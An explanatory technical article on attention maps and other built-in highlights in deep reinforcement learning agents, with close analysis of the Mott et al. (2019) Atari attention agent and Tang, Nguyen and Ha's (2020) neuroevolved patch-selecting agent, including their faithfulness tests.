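# Attention and other built-in highlights of what a reinforcement learning agent uses from its input

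## How an agent's design can show what it looks at, and what would make that display faithful

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Most agents now compute their actions with neural networks, whose parameters don't directly show which part of the input led to a given action. Some designers therefore build a step into the agent that indicates which parts of the input it uses. The network may assign a weight to every region of the screen before it computes the action, or it may discard all but a few regions. Anyone can then draw the weights or the remaining regions over the image. Such a display is one kind of highlight, which is any marking of parts of the input as influential for an action, however it is produced. A highlight is useful only to the extent that the action depended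 on the parts it marks.

### Reinforcement learning in outline

The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each time step $t$, the agent receives the state $s_t$ of its environment and outputs an action $a_t$. The environment returns a number, the reward $r_t$, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. In the video game Pong, a common test case, the state is the picture on the screen, the actions move a paddle, and the reward is a point won or lost. A state feature is one part of what the agent receives at a time step, such as a pixel, an image patch, a sensor reading, or the description of one vehicle in a driving task.

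A policy $\pi$ maps each state to either a single action or a probability $\pi(a|s)$ for each possible action. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return. The return is the sum $G_t = \sum_i \gamma^i r_{t+i}$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count less than near ones. Value functions predict this return. The state-value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows $\pi$. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$.

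*A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) sorts training methods by which of these objects the network learns. A value-based method such as the Deep Q-Network trains a network to estimate $Q$ for every action, then takes the action with the highest estimate. A policy-based method adjusts the policy itself, so that actions with high returns become more probable. Actor-critic agents combine the two, with an actor that outputs the policy and a critic that estimates the value, often as two outputs of one network. The designer has to specify which output a highlight explains, because the part of the screen that affects the critic's estimate may differ from the part that affects the choice of action.

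Many agents receive only an observation, which contains less information than the full state. For example, one frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Designers often add a recurrent network such as an LSTM (long short-term memory), which carries a vector of numbers from one step to the next. The action then depends on every frame so far, but a highlight drawn on the current frame can't show what the agent used from earlier frames.

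"Importance" has two meanings in this literature, and *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) separates them as feature-level and state-level explanation. Feature-level methods, the subject here, try to identify which parts of a single state mattered for an action, while state-level methods look for the moments of an episode that mattered for its outcome.

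Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives an idea of how common built-in highlights are, based on more than 250 papers up to 2024. The survey finds 54 works that explain single actions by the importance of state features. Of those, 32 use saliency maps, which are heat maps of estimated influence laid over an image. The maps come from attention mechanisms in 15 of the 32, disturbances of the input in 10 and gradients in 7. These figures probably understate the field, since Saulières does not try to cover saliency maps exhaustively and uses the term only where the state is an image, which excludes, for example, a set of weights on nearby vehicles.

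### Saliency maps made after training

A post-hoc highlight is one that somebody computes about a finished agent. The procedure that matters most for what follows, because later tests of attention use it as a yardstick, comes from Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. It blurs one spot of the current frame and measures how far the output of the policy moves. The blurred frame is

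$$\tilde I_t = M_{ij}\odot B_t + (1-M_{ij})\odot I_t.$$

Here $I_t$ is the frame, $B_t$ is a copy of it under a Gaussian blur with $\sigma = 3$, and $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The mask $M_{ij}$ is a bell-shaped bump centred on pixel $(i,j)$ with a standard deviation of five pixels, so the picture stays sharp except around that point. If the ball lies there, the network becomes less certain of its position. A grey square would also hide the ball, but it would introduce an edge and a colour that were not in the scene, and the network might react to those. The saliency of the spot is then

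$$S_\pi(t,i,j)=\tfrac12\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t})-\pi_u(I'_{1:t})\rVert^2,$$

where $\pi_u$ stands for the logits, the raw scores (one per action) that the last layer turns into probabilities, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence of frames with only the newest one blurred. Greydanus and colleagues computed this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which on their 80 by 80 frames makes 256 blurred versions of each frame, and enlarged the result to the size of the screen. Replacing the logits by the value estimate gives a separate map for the critic.

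The formula adds up changes in the scores of all actions, including those the agent was never close to taking. It also registers a blur that raises every logit by the same amount, although this doesn't change any action's probability. *Explain Your Move* (2019) argues that perturbation maps often mark regions irrelevant to the action taken. It proposes SARFA, which scores a feature by its effect on the relative expected reward of the chosen action and lowers the score if the feature mainly affects the expected rewards of other actions.

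A second limit is that a map made by blurring only the latest frame doesn't show what the agent uses from memory. When the ball approached the agent's paddle in Pong, the map highlighted the paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues attribute this to the game's determinism, since the ball and opponent move so predictably that the agent hardly needs to check them in each frame. But an LSTM that had already stored the ball's course would give the same map. In a first attempt to measure memory separately, they shrank the LSTM's cell state by 1 percent and found that the policy was most sensitive to this just before the ball met the paddle, in both Pong and Breakout. They call the result preliminary because the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

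Gradient methods compute the derivative of an output with respect to each input pixel, rather than blurring the input. The derivative measures how strongly a tiny change in a pixel would affect the output. The resulting maps take little compute but are often hard to read, partly because the change the derivative describes may not correspond to any picture the game could show.

### How attention produces its weights

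An attention mechanism computes weights on the way to the action. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave the version that most later work builds on, in a network for translating text. Take an image that earlier layers have turned into $n$ vectors, one per region. Learned matrices convert each vector into a key $k_i$, which serves for matching, and a value $v_i$, which holds the content to pass on. The network also computes a query $q$, a vector of the same length $d_k$ as the keys. The dot product $q\cdot k_i$ is large when query and key point the same way. The network divides each dot product by $\sqrt{d_k}$, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and adds up the values in proportion:

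$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_j \exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad z=\sum_i \alpha_i v_i.$$

For many queries at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, this becomes $\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}(QK^T/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$. The $\alpha_i$, called attention weights, are positive and sum to one. Laying them over the regions they belong to produces an attention map.

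For example, suppose three regions contain the ball, the paddle and the score display, and their scaled dot products are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which normalize to weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The map therefore shows a bright ball, a dim paddle and a nearly dark score display.

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the softmax from becoming too extreme. If the components of query and key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so with $d_k = 64$ typical scores would have a magnitude of around 8. A softmax over such scores puts almost all the weight on one element and leaves very small gradients to learn from. Vaswani and colleagues also run several attention computations, or heads, in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. The encoder has eight heads in each of six layers, which gives 48 sets of weights for one input,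 and a person who wants a single picture has to select among them or average them. They designed the system for translation quality and training speed, and mention interpretability as a possible side benefit.

Weights of this kind are soft attention, in which every element gets some share, whereas hard attention passes on only selected elements. *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) describes soft and hard versions of a program that writes captions for photographs, and the weight $\alpha_i$ has a different meaning in each. In the soft version, it is the relative importance of location $i$ in a blend of all locations. In the hard version, the program draws one location at random and uses only that location for the next word, and $\alpha_i$ is the probability of drawing location $i$.

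Ordinary gradient descent can train the whole soft version because the blend changes smoothly with the weights. Xu and colleagues had to train the hard version differently because a randomly drawn location doesn't change smoothly. They used REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning rule that treats the choice of location as an action and the log-probability of the correct caption as its reward. To reduce the noise in REINFORCE's estimates, they subtracted a running average of past rewards, rewarded spread-out weights, and used the soft blend instead of the drawn location for half of the images.

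### What a built-in highlight can guarantee

An intrinsic highlight is part of the computation that produces the action. The surveys use "intrinsic" more strictly. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) uses it for models that a person can understand directly, such as a small decision tree, and lists attention maps among the explanations drawn from policies that are not interpretable. This is fair, because an agent with attention is still a neural network before and after the attention step, and only the attention weights can be read directly.

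Those weights can nevertheless support a claim that no blurring experiment can. Suppose that the weighted sum $z$ is a bottleneck, so all current input must pass through it in reduced form before affecting the action. If a region's weight is exactly zero, the wiring alone guarantees that its value vector cannot reach the action at that step. A large weight shows only that the region's content was available to later layers, and the action may not have depended on it.

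Soft attention does not strictly exclude any part of the input, because a softmax never outputs an exact zero. Hard attention does exclude regions, but the discarded regions were also scored when the model selected which ones to keep, so a change in one of them could have altered the selection.

### Faithfulness and how to test it

A highlight is faithful to the degree that it matches the features that actually determine the agent's output, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to a person. A highlight can easily be plausible without being faithful, since a bright spot on the ball in Pong looks right whether or not the agent uses the ball. Milani and colleagues warn that verbal explanations that imitate human reasons may create unwarranted trust if they are plausible but not grounded in the agent's decision process, and the same warning applies to visual highlights.

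Greydanus and colleagues tested their blurring method on agents for which they knew beforehand what a faithful saliency map should highlight. They had a strong agent play Pong, Breakout and SpaceInvaders, and encoded its most probable action as a row of "hint pixels" at the top of each frame. One group of new agents learned to predict the strong agent's policy from these frames. A control group learned the same task with random values in the hint pixels, so it had to rely on the rest of the frame. After 3 million frames, all the new agents scored at or above human level. The experimenters could tell the groups apart from their saliency maps in all three games, but not by watching them play. This is good evidence that the method can find a feature known to be decisive. It is weaker evidence about ordinary agents, whose decisive features are not known in advance, and it does not show that an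 agent ignores the regions a map leaves dark.

Such checks are rare. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers usually make maps for one trained agent on a few state-action pairs and inspect them by eye. The paper identifies only two studies that had moved towards systematic measurement. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that the explanations people draw from saliency maps are often unfalsifiable.

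Two simple tests can show that a highlight is wrong. If only the parts of the input it marks are removed, the agent's action should change. If only those parts are kept, the action should stay the same. Cheng and colleagues describe both tests as the common approach to measuring fidelity, though the studies they have in mind measure the agent's performance instead of single actions. In those studies, removing the critical features should lower performance substantially, while removing the uncritical ones should make little difference. Measuring performance is easier but less sensitive. A Pong agent can often wait one step before moving its paddle and still win the point, so a highlight may be wrong about many individual actions even when the score changes as expected.

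Neither test is sufficient alone, and a highlight that marks the whole screen passes both. Comparisons therefore have to hold the number of marked features fixed, as Cheng and colleagues do when they define a fidelity score. If an agent could read the right move from either the hint pixels or the ball, removing only the hint pixels would change nothing, so the remove test would wrongly suggest that the agent doesn't use them, though the keep test would detect their use. A network also outputs an action even when the screen is blank. If that default action is "stay put", a good highlight may fail the remove test in every state where the agent stays put. Measuring the shift in all the action probabilities helps, because a probability can fall without the top choice changing.

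Removing part of an image means replacing its pixels with other values. The result may look like nothing in the agent's training, and the action may then change just because the image is unfamiliar. Alternatively, researchers can change the game or traffic scene itself, such as by moving the ball or deleting a car, so that the agent receives an input that could really occur.

### Where information slips past the weights

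A bypass is a route by which information reaches the action without appearing in the highlight. The transformer of Vaswani and colleagues has one around every attention step. Each sub-layer outputs $\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x+\mathrm{Sublayer}(x))$, so the input $x$ is added to whatever the attention computed from it. A position that receives no attention weight from any position, including itself, still passes its own content to the next layer. Designers want to keep these residual connections because they make deep networks trainable.

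Memory is the other common bypass. Before the captioning program of Xu and colleagues writes the first word, it sets the initial state of its LSTM from the plain average of all location vectors. In both the hard and soft versions, every caption therefore starts from a summary of the entire photograph that no attention map displays. Such routes can be found by tracing the network's diagram, but it takes experiments to measure how much information they carry in practice.

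Information from different image regions can mix before it reaches the attention layer. An attention weight applies to a vector, which corresponds to an image region only if the earlier layers kept the regions separate. For this reason, Xu and colleagues took their vectors from a lower convolutional layer, whereas previous captioning systems had used a layer that merges the whole image. Even convolutions blur the correspondence. The network of Greydanus and colleagues has four convolutional layers, each with filters three pixels wide and a step of two, and reduces an 80 by 80 frame to a 5 by 5 grid. If they had applied attention to that grid, each weight would have referred to a window of up to 31 by 31 pixels, about 15 percent of the frame, overlapping its neighbours by nearly half its width. A cell over the ball could be bright because of a paddle a dozen pixels away. The problem is worse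 in a stack of self-attention layers, because after one layer each vector may contain information from every position.

Finally, the map shows only the weight $\alpha_i$, while region $i$ adds $\alpha_i v_i$ to the sum. In the earlier example, the ball, the paddle and the score display have weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If their values are the single numbers 0.1, 1 and 5, their contributions are about 0.07, 0.24 and 0.45. The score display is almost dark on the map, yet it contributes more than the other two together. The sum's effect on the action also depends on the later layers, which is part of why researchers dispute whether attention weights explain decisions at all.

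The soft captioning program also multiplies the whole blend by a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1, which it computes for each word from the LSTM's previous state. When $\beta$ is close to zero, the image contributes almost nothing to that step, but the weights still sum to one and the map looks the same as it would with $\beta$ at its maximum.

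## An Atari agent that must query the screen: Mott and colleagues, 2019

An early Atari agent with built-in attention came out of a hackathon in 2015. In *Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network*, Sorokin, Seleznev and colleagues (2015) placed an attention step between the convolutional layers of a Deep Q-Network and an LSTM. The convolutional layers turn an 84 by 84 grey frame into a 7 by 7 grid of vectors. A small network scores each of the 49 vectors using its content and the LSTM's previous state, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. The LSTM receives the weighted sum in the soft version and a single randomly drawn vector in the hard version. With about half the parameters of the original network, the soft agent reached a best average score of 7,263 on Seaquest, against 1,284 for the Deep Q-Network. On Breakout it reached 11, against 241. The published maps still show its attention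 following the ball in Breakout, so a map can look sensible even when the agent plays badly. The team's short account, 5vision's *Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network* (2016), describes the weights as the importance of each screen area for the current decision, but the team compared only scores and never tested that description.

Four years later, Mott, Zoran and colleagues at DeepMind built a soft-attention agent and examined its attention maps much more closely, in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019). All the information the agent gets from the current frame passes through its attention step, and its memory determines what the attention selects.

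### One time step

At each step the agent receives one colour frame of 210 by 160 pixels. The frame passes through two convolutional layers and then a convolutional LSTM, whose memory is a grid of vectors instead of a single vector. The LSTM updates each cell of the grid from that cell and its immediate neighbours. Its output is a grid of 27 by 20 cells with 128 numbers in each. The agent splits each cell's numbers into a key of 8 and a value of 120.

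To every key and every value it then appends the same 64 numbers, which encode where the cell lies. Mott and colleagues call this code the spatial basis. A typical entry is

$$S_{i,j,(u,v)}=\cos(\pi u i/h)\,\cos(\pi v j/w),$$

where $i$ and $j$ are the row and column of the cell, $h=27$ and $w=20$ are the dimensions of the grid, and $u$ and $v$ are frequencies. Four even and four odd wave functions in each direction give $8\times 8=64$ products. The agent needs the code because it is about to add up the whole grid, and a sum is the same whatever order the cells come in. Without it, the later layers would have little to show whether an enemy was on the left or the right.

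A network of three layers $Q_\psi$ computes four queries from $s_{t-1}$, the state in which a second, ordinary LSTM ended the previous step:

$$(q^1,\dots,q^4)=Q_\psi(s_{t-1}).$$

Each query has 72 numbers, the same length as a key with its position code. The agent multiplies query $n$ with the extended key $K_{i,j}$ of every cell and applies a softmax over the grid:

$$\tilde A^n_{i,j}=\sum_l q^n_l K_{i,j,l},\qquad A^n_{i,j}=\frac{\exp \tilde A^n_{i,j}}{\sum_{i',j'}\exp \tilde A^n_{i',j'}}.$$

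The weights $A^n$ form the attention map of head $n$. The agent uses them to add up the extended values $V$ into an answer vector,

$$a^n_c=\sum_{i,j}A^n_{i,j}V_{i,j,c}.$$

The four answers go into a small network together with the four queries, the previous action and the previous reward. The network's output updates the second LSTM, and further layers use the LSTM's output to compute the action probabilities and the estimated state value. The updated LSTM state supplies the queries for the next step.

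This is the attention of Vaswani and colleagues without the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. A more important difference is that their translation network computes its queries from the input, while this agent computes them from memory, before the current frame has had any effect. The agent therefore needs two steps to follow up on something unexpected, one to register it and another to direct a query at it. Each step lasts four game frames, because the system repeats every action four times. Mott and colleagues call queries that come from memory top-down.

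The current frame can affect the action only through the four answers, because no residual connection bypasses the attention step. The answers contain $4\times 184=736$ numbers, 256 of which encode position, while the frame contains 100,800. If a cell has a weight near zero in all four maps, its value vector contributes almost nothing to the action at that time step.

### How many pixels feed one cell

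Stretched over the frame, each cell of the map covers about 8 by 8 pixels, but its vector depends on a much larger window. The layer sizes in the paper's appendix determine how large. The first convolutional layer has filters 8 pixels wide that move in steps of 4. The second layer combines four neighbouring outputs of the first in each direction, which together span $8+3\times 4=20$ pixels, and its step of 2 places neighbouring cells 8 pixels apart. The convolutional LSTM then combines 3 by 3 cells, which adds another 8 pixels on every side:

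$$20+2\times 8=36.$$

One cell therefore draws on 36 by 36 pixels of the current frame, or 3.9 percent of the screen, and shares 28 of its 36 columns with the cell beside it. (The main text mentions three convolutional layers where the appendix lists two. The two listed layers do produce a 27 by 20 grid, and a third would only widen the window.)

The agent may therefore still use the pixels beneath a dark cell, because a bright cell nearby can include information from them. A pixel can be safely ruled out for the current step only if it is more than about 18 pixels, horizontally or vertically, from the centre of every cell with appreciable weight.

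For earlier frames the window is wider. A convolutional LSTM also convolves its own previous output, normally with the same 3 by 3 kernel, so information can move one cell in any direction at each step. A cell's vector may then contain information from 52 by 52 pixels of the previous frame, 68 by 68 of the one before, and in general, up to the edges of the screen, from a square with sides of

$$W(k)=36+16k$$

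pixels for the frame $k$ steps back. For a cell in the middle of the grid, this square covers the whole screen at 12 steps back. For a corner cell that takes 25 steps, or 100 game frames. These are upper limits, since the trained filters may use only a small part of the window and the LSTM can erase what it stored. But a bright cell may owe its influence to something that was elsewhere on the screen a second ago, and the map would look the same.

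### Queries for content and queries for position

Each key consists of 8 numbers that depend on the image and 64 that depend only on position, so every score before the softmax is a sum of two parts:

$$\mathrm{what}_{i,j}=\sum_{l=1}^{8}q_lK_{i,j,l},\qquad \mathrm{where}_{i,j}=\sum_{l=1}^{64}q_{l+8}S_{i,j,l}.$$

A query with zeros in its position part gives high weight to cells with certain content, which could be ghosts in Ms Pacman, wherever they are. The position code in the answer carries their location to the LSTM. A query with zeros in its content part selects a fixed place, and the answer carries whatever is there. A query can also combine the two, for example to pick out enemies in the top left corner.

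Mott and colleagues showed this division by colouring each cell by the difference between the two parts, red for content and blue for position. They capped the difference at $\pm\log 10$, where one part multiplies a cell's weight by ten times as much as the other, and scaled the colour by the attention weight. In the racing game Enduro, one head used a mix of content and position while it scanned the horizon, then shifted to content once a car appeared and it followed the car. Another head attended to a spot ahead of the player's car, mostly by position. A third followed the player's car and the score, mostly by content.

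The colours can mislead, though, because adding the same number to every score changes the colours but not the softmax's output. If the content part were 5 in every cell and the position part varied between 0 and 2, position alone would determine the map, yet every cell would be red. Subtracting each part's average over the grid before comparing the two would remove this problem.

### Scanning, trip wires and attention to empty space

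In most games the maps are bright on the player's own figure, enemies, power-ups and the score display. The score helps predict the return, and the same four answers feed both the value estimate and the policy, so the score display may be bright even if it doesn't affect the choice of action.

In Ms Pacman and Alien, both set in mazes, Mott and colleagues saw the attention run along the corridors the player could take next. When it reached a ghost, the attention or the player took another route. They interpret this as forward planning. In Breakout, the attention is spread out at first, then contracts to a point on the ball's path once the ball passes a certain height. The agent moves towards the ball when it crosses that point, which they describe as a "trip wire". In Space Invaders, two such spots move with the player's ship, one on each side, and the ship moves away when a bullet enters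 either of them.

Saliency by blurring can't reveal a trip wire. Until the bullet arrives, the watched spot is plain black background, so blurring it changes neither the image nor the policy's output. The computed saliency is therefore zero, even if the agent stays where it is because the spot is empty. An attention map can still show the spot as bright, because the weight depends on the query and the key, whether or not an object is there.

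That brightness is still ambiguous. The weights of each head must sum to one, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even in a frame where it contributes nothing useful. The agent may also be reading the convolutional LSTM's memory of what was there earlier. Any competent player dodges a bullet close to its ship, so the dodge alone doesn't show that the attention triggered it. A better test would compare the agent's reactions to the same bullet with the attention at that spot intact and then suppressed. The paper's evidence is a selection of frames and videos, and Atrey and colleagues found that people draw unfalsifiable explanations from this kind of material.

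The maps are also less readable in some games than in others. The project page *Pay attention to windows*, which promotes a competing design, calls the maps of Mott's agent almost random in Boxing, Ice Hockey, Chopper Command and Crazy Climber. The agent scored well only in Boxing and Crazy Climber, at more than six times the human level, although the page describes its scores in all four games as good. The page judges the maps by eye, so it shows that they look implausible in these games, but they may still be faithful. A diffuse map can carry precise information. For example, if one channel of the value vectors is large for ghosts and zero for everything else, even a uniform average over the grid indicates whether a ghost is present.

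### Scores, and the effect of the top-down queries

Mott and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of 57 Atari games. They compared the attention agent with two baselines that had a deeper convolutional network and no attention, one of them with an LSTM on top. Scores are on a scale that DeepMind (2020) defines as 0 percent for random play and 100 percent for human level. The attention agent had a median score of 407.1 percent, against 284.5 percent for the baseline without an LSTM and 45.0 percent for the one with it. The mean scores, in the same order, were 1,649, 1,479.5 and 1,222 percent.

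These 2019 results support the claim that the bottleneck reduced overall performance little, but not that it made the agent better. In individual games, the attention agent beats the baseline without memory in 26, loses in 26 and ties in 5. The LSTM baseline is a weak comparison because it barely got beyond random play in Pong, Seaquest and Alien, which suggests failed training more than a limit of the design. The medians of all 57 listed games are 401.1, 275.0 and 26.2 percent, slightly lower than the published ones. The published figures fit 56 games with one low-scoring game left out, but the ranking is the same either way.

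In some games, the attention agent did far worse than the baseline without memory. It scored 12.3 percent in Chopper Command, compared with the baseline's 5,885.2 percent, and 2.1 percent in Battle Zone, compared with 151.9 percent. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the machine learning conference that published the paper, asked why the agent didn't fall back on uniform attention in such games. Mott and colleagues replied that uniform weights average the whole screen and blur local detail. They also suspected that the bottleneck makes learning harder, since the agent can credit a reward to the right object only if it was already attending to that object.

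In a master's thesis at Freiburg, *Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks*, George (2021) reports that a reimplementation performed reasonably well on Enduro but failed to learn the long-term dependencies in Breakout and Pacman. The shorter training may explain the failure, since the runs for those two games lasted 60 million steps, while Mott and colleagues report two billion for the agents in their ablation.

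Mott and colleagues tested whether the top-down queries mattered by training two ablated variants of the agent on seven games. One variant had learned queries that stayed the same in every frame. The other had no queries and weighted each cell by the length of its key vector. In both, the vision layers alone determined the attention, which Mott and colleagues call bottom-up.

| Game | Top-down queries | Fixed queries | Length of key |
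|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 903.6% | 225.7% | 547.5% |
| Asteroids | 541.1% | 88.0% | 126.4% |
| Berzerk | 1,153.9% | 285.3% | 334.1% |
| Enduro | 274.7% | 274.8% | 274.5% |
| Ms Pacman | 414.3% | 198.4% | 199.6% |
| Seaquest | 28.2% | 1,435.9% | 49.4% |
| Space Invaders | 3,512.8% | 1,798.1% | 2,395.2% |

The median score was 541.1 percent with top-down queries, 274.7 percent with fixed queries and 274.5 percent with key lengths. The paper describes significant drops in six of the seven games, but its table shows them in five, because all three agents did equally well on Enduro. Both of the lower medians are Enduro scores.

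Seaquest is harder to interpret because the same top-down design scored 28.2 percent here and 546.5 percent in the main comparison. Mott and colleagues suggest that the game's enemies follow such a regular pattern that the agent has little need for sequential decisions. But when two results differ nearly twentyfold, a single score per game is weak evidence for any explanation. Five games show a drop, and the drops in Asteroids and Berzerk are large enough to be more convincing.

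A NeurIPS reviewer also questioned what the ablation had removed. Top-down queries carry information about the overall course of the game and change from step to step. A variant with fixed queries lacks both properties, so either could explain the gain. The reviewer proposed an agent with a separate learned attention mask for each time step, which would have kept only the change over time. Mott and colleagues answered that the bottom-up variants could already vary over time, because the convolutional LSTM carries information forward, though only locally. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because information that moves one cell per step can still cross the whole screen in 25 steps. The variants therefore did not entirely lack global information.

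### Tests of whether the maps are faithful

Mott and colleagues tried to check the maps in several ways, most directly by removing the weak part of the attention from a trained agent. They set every weight below a tenth of its map's maximum to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and let the agent play on. Over 15 runs per setting, the score was $88\pm11$ percent of the original in Breakout, $89\pm13$ percent in Ms Pacman, $116\pm29$ percent in Seaquest and $98\pm12$ percent in Space Invaders. They concluded that the agent mostly uses the regions with high weight.

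This is a version of the keep test, and it gives fair evidence that the agent doesn't depend on collecting small amounts of information from all over the screen. However, the margins are wide enough to be compatible with a loss of a fifth of the score in Breakout or Ms Pacman. The cut also removes nearly every cell from a sharply peaked map but none from a perfectly uniform one, where every weight equals the maximum. Mott and colleagues found both peaked and diffuse heads in the frames they examined from Ms Pacman and Space Invaders, so knowing what share of each head's total weight the cut removed would help in judging the result.

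The cut also leaves all the bright regions in place, so it can't show that each of them mattered. A map with ten bright spots would pass this test even if the agent used only two of them.

Another test used Seaquest, in which the player steers a submarine and shoots at fish that appear in a regular pattern. Mott and colleagues pasted a fish into the frames at the start of an episode, coming from the left, which never happened in training. They changed only the pixels that the agent received, so the fish didn't exist in the game itself. The agent's attention went to the fish, and the submarine moved towards it, fired and turned away. Since the shot couldn't destroy the fish, it remained visible, and the submarine turned back and fired again.

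The NeurIPS reviewer who questioned the ablation called this test extremely convincing. It does rule out that the agent was only replaying a memorized routine, since the picture on the screen clearly changed what it did. It is weaker evidence that the attention map shows what determined the action. A fish that attracts attention and provokes a shot would produce this sequence even if the displayed weights were a poor guide to what determined the shot. A test that changes a region the maps leave dark is missing; if the maps are faithful, the action should stay the same. The published example is also a single sequence from one game, with a familiar kind of object in an unfamiliar place.

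Finally, Mott and colleagues compared the attention maps with saliency maps computed by the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues. They applied the blur to a single frame after more than 200 unaltered ones. For the policy, they measured the change in action probabilities instead of logits. Like Greydanus and colleagues, they made a separate map for the value estimate. In Ms Pacman, the saliency for the policy lay mostly around the player and coincided with the map of one attention head. The saliency for the value estimate coincided with the map of another head, whose attention extended further ahead through the maze. In the baseline without memory, the value estimate was sensitive mainly to the score display.

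Part of this agreement follows from the architecture. Blurring a region far from every bright cell can hardly change the output, because the current frame affects the action only through the cells the agent attends to. The finding that blurring the bright regions did change the output is more informative, because a large attention weight alone doesn't guarantee it. Blurring also helped to separate heads that affect the policy from heads that affect the value estimate, which the attention maps don't distinguish. But Mott and colleagues judged the match by eye and gave no measure of overlap. The comparison also can't test the trip wires, because the blurring method can't detect anything in empty space.

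### What the agent remembers

None of these tests measures how much of an action comes from memory. The agent receives one frame at a time, so it can only get the direction of a ball or bullet from one of its two memories. The convolutional LSTM stores information by location, and the attention maps at least show which of its cells the agent reads. They don't show what the agent uses from the second LSTM, which holds whatever it retained from earlier answers. That LSTM's state feeds directly into the computation of the action, so it can affect the action without appearing in the current map. If the agent attended to a ghost ten steps ago and is still fleeing from it, the current map may show only an empty corridor.

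This memory can hold information from much earlier in an episode. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Lovering, 2019), a reimplementation for a reproducibility challenge, clears both memories only between episodes. The original training procedure sends gradients back through 50 steps, or 200 game frames, so it can directly shape what the agent retains over that period. Showing the attention maps from preceding steps alongside the current one would recover part of the missing information, since everything the second LSTM knows about earlier frames passed through those maps, but it would not show which earlier answers the LSTM kept.

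Mott and colleagues caution that the maps may not fully explain a decision. Their bottleneck supports a narrower claim about which regions of the vision layers' output could supply new information at a given step.

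## An evolved agent that acts on ten patches of the screen: Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020

Mott's agent uses a weighted blend of the whole screen, whereas the agent in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020) selects ten patches. It divides each frame into 529 patches, ranks them with self-attention, and passes only the positions of the top ten to the network that chooses the action. Those ten patches, drawn as white squares over the screen, are the highlight. Tang and colleagues call the resulting policies "directly interpretable in pixel space". Selecting only the top ten rules out ordinary gradient descent, so they trained the agent by neuroevolution, which varies a neural network's parameters and selects among the variants by total score.

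### From 529 patches to ten positions

The agent first shrinks the frame to 96 by 96 pixels with three colour channels. It then moves a window of 7 by 7 pixels over the frame in steps of 4 pixels. The window fits in $\lfloor (96-7)/4 \rfloor + 1 = 23$ places in each direction, which gives $23^2=529$ patches, and neighbouring patches overlap by 3 pixels. Each patch consists of $7\times7\times3=147$ numbers, which form one row of a matrix $X$.

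Two learned linear layers turn every patch into a key and a query of only four numbers each. The agent then compares all patches with one another:

$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(XW_k)(XW_q)^T}{\sqrt{147}}\right).$$

The result is a 529 by 529 matrix in which the softmax makes every row sum to one. Tang and colleagues interpret this as a vote. Row $i$ describes how patch $i$ divides a single vote among all patches, including itself, and the sum of column $j$ is the total that patch $j$ receives:

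$$v_j=\sum_{i=1}^{529}A_{ij}.$$

They call $v_j$ the importance of the patch. The average importance is always one, because 529 votes go to 529 patches.

The agent sorts the patches by importance, keeps the top ten, and looks up the row and column of each one's centre, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. These 20 numbers are all that the controller, an LSTM with 16 units, receives from the current frame. An output layer turns the LSTM's output into the action. Unlike an ordinary attention layer, the agent has no value vectors and does not use $A$ to blend the contents of the patches.

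The selection has no position code, unlike the keys of Mott's agent, so two patches with identical pixels get identical importance wherever they lie. The controller uses only the positions of the selected patches, not their contents. The web version of Tang, Nguyen and Ha's *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (2020) points out that the selection also gets no feedback from the controller. A given frame therefore always produces the same ten patches, whatever happened before, whereas the attention map of Mott's agent also depends on its memory.

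The whole agent has 3,667 parameters:

| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Key layer | $147\times4+4$ | 592 |
| Query layer | $147\times4+4$ | 592 |
| LSTM | $4\times(20\times16+16\times16+2\times16)$ | 2,432 |
| Output layer | $16\times3+3$ | 51 |

The factor of 4 in the LSTM comes from its three gates and candidate memory, each with its own weights for the 20 inputs and the 16 previous outputs.

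### Training without gradients

Suppose the patch ranked tenth has an importance of 3.2 and the patch ranked eleventh has 3.1. A tiny change to the key layer alters both values slightly, but the controller still receives the same ten positions and the action stays the same, so the derivative of the action with respect to the key layer is zero. A larger change may swap the two patches. One of the positions then jumps, perhaps from one side of the screen to the other, and the derivative doesn't exist where the patches swap. Gradient descent can't use the derivative to improve the selection in either case.

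Xu and colleagues got around this by using REINFORCE for their hard attention, and Cordonnier, Mahendran and colleagues (2021) later proposed a differentiable version of the top-$K$ step in *Differentiable Patch Selection for Image Recognition*. But Elsayed, Kornblith and Le write in *Saccader* that hard attention is difficult to train from class labels alone and has scaled poorly to complex datasets, though they credit it with some interpretability by design.

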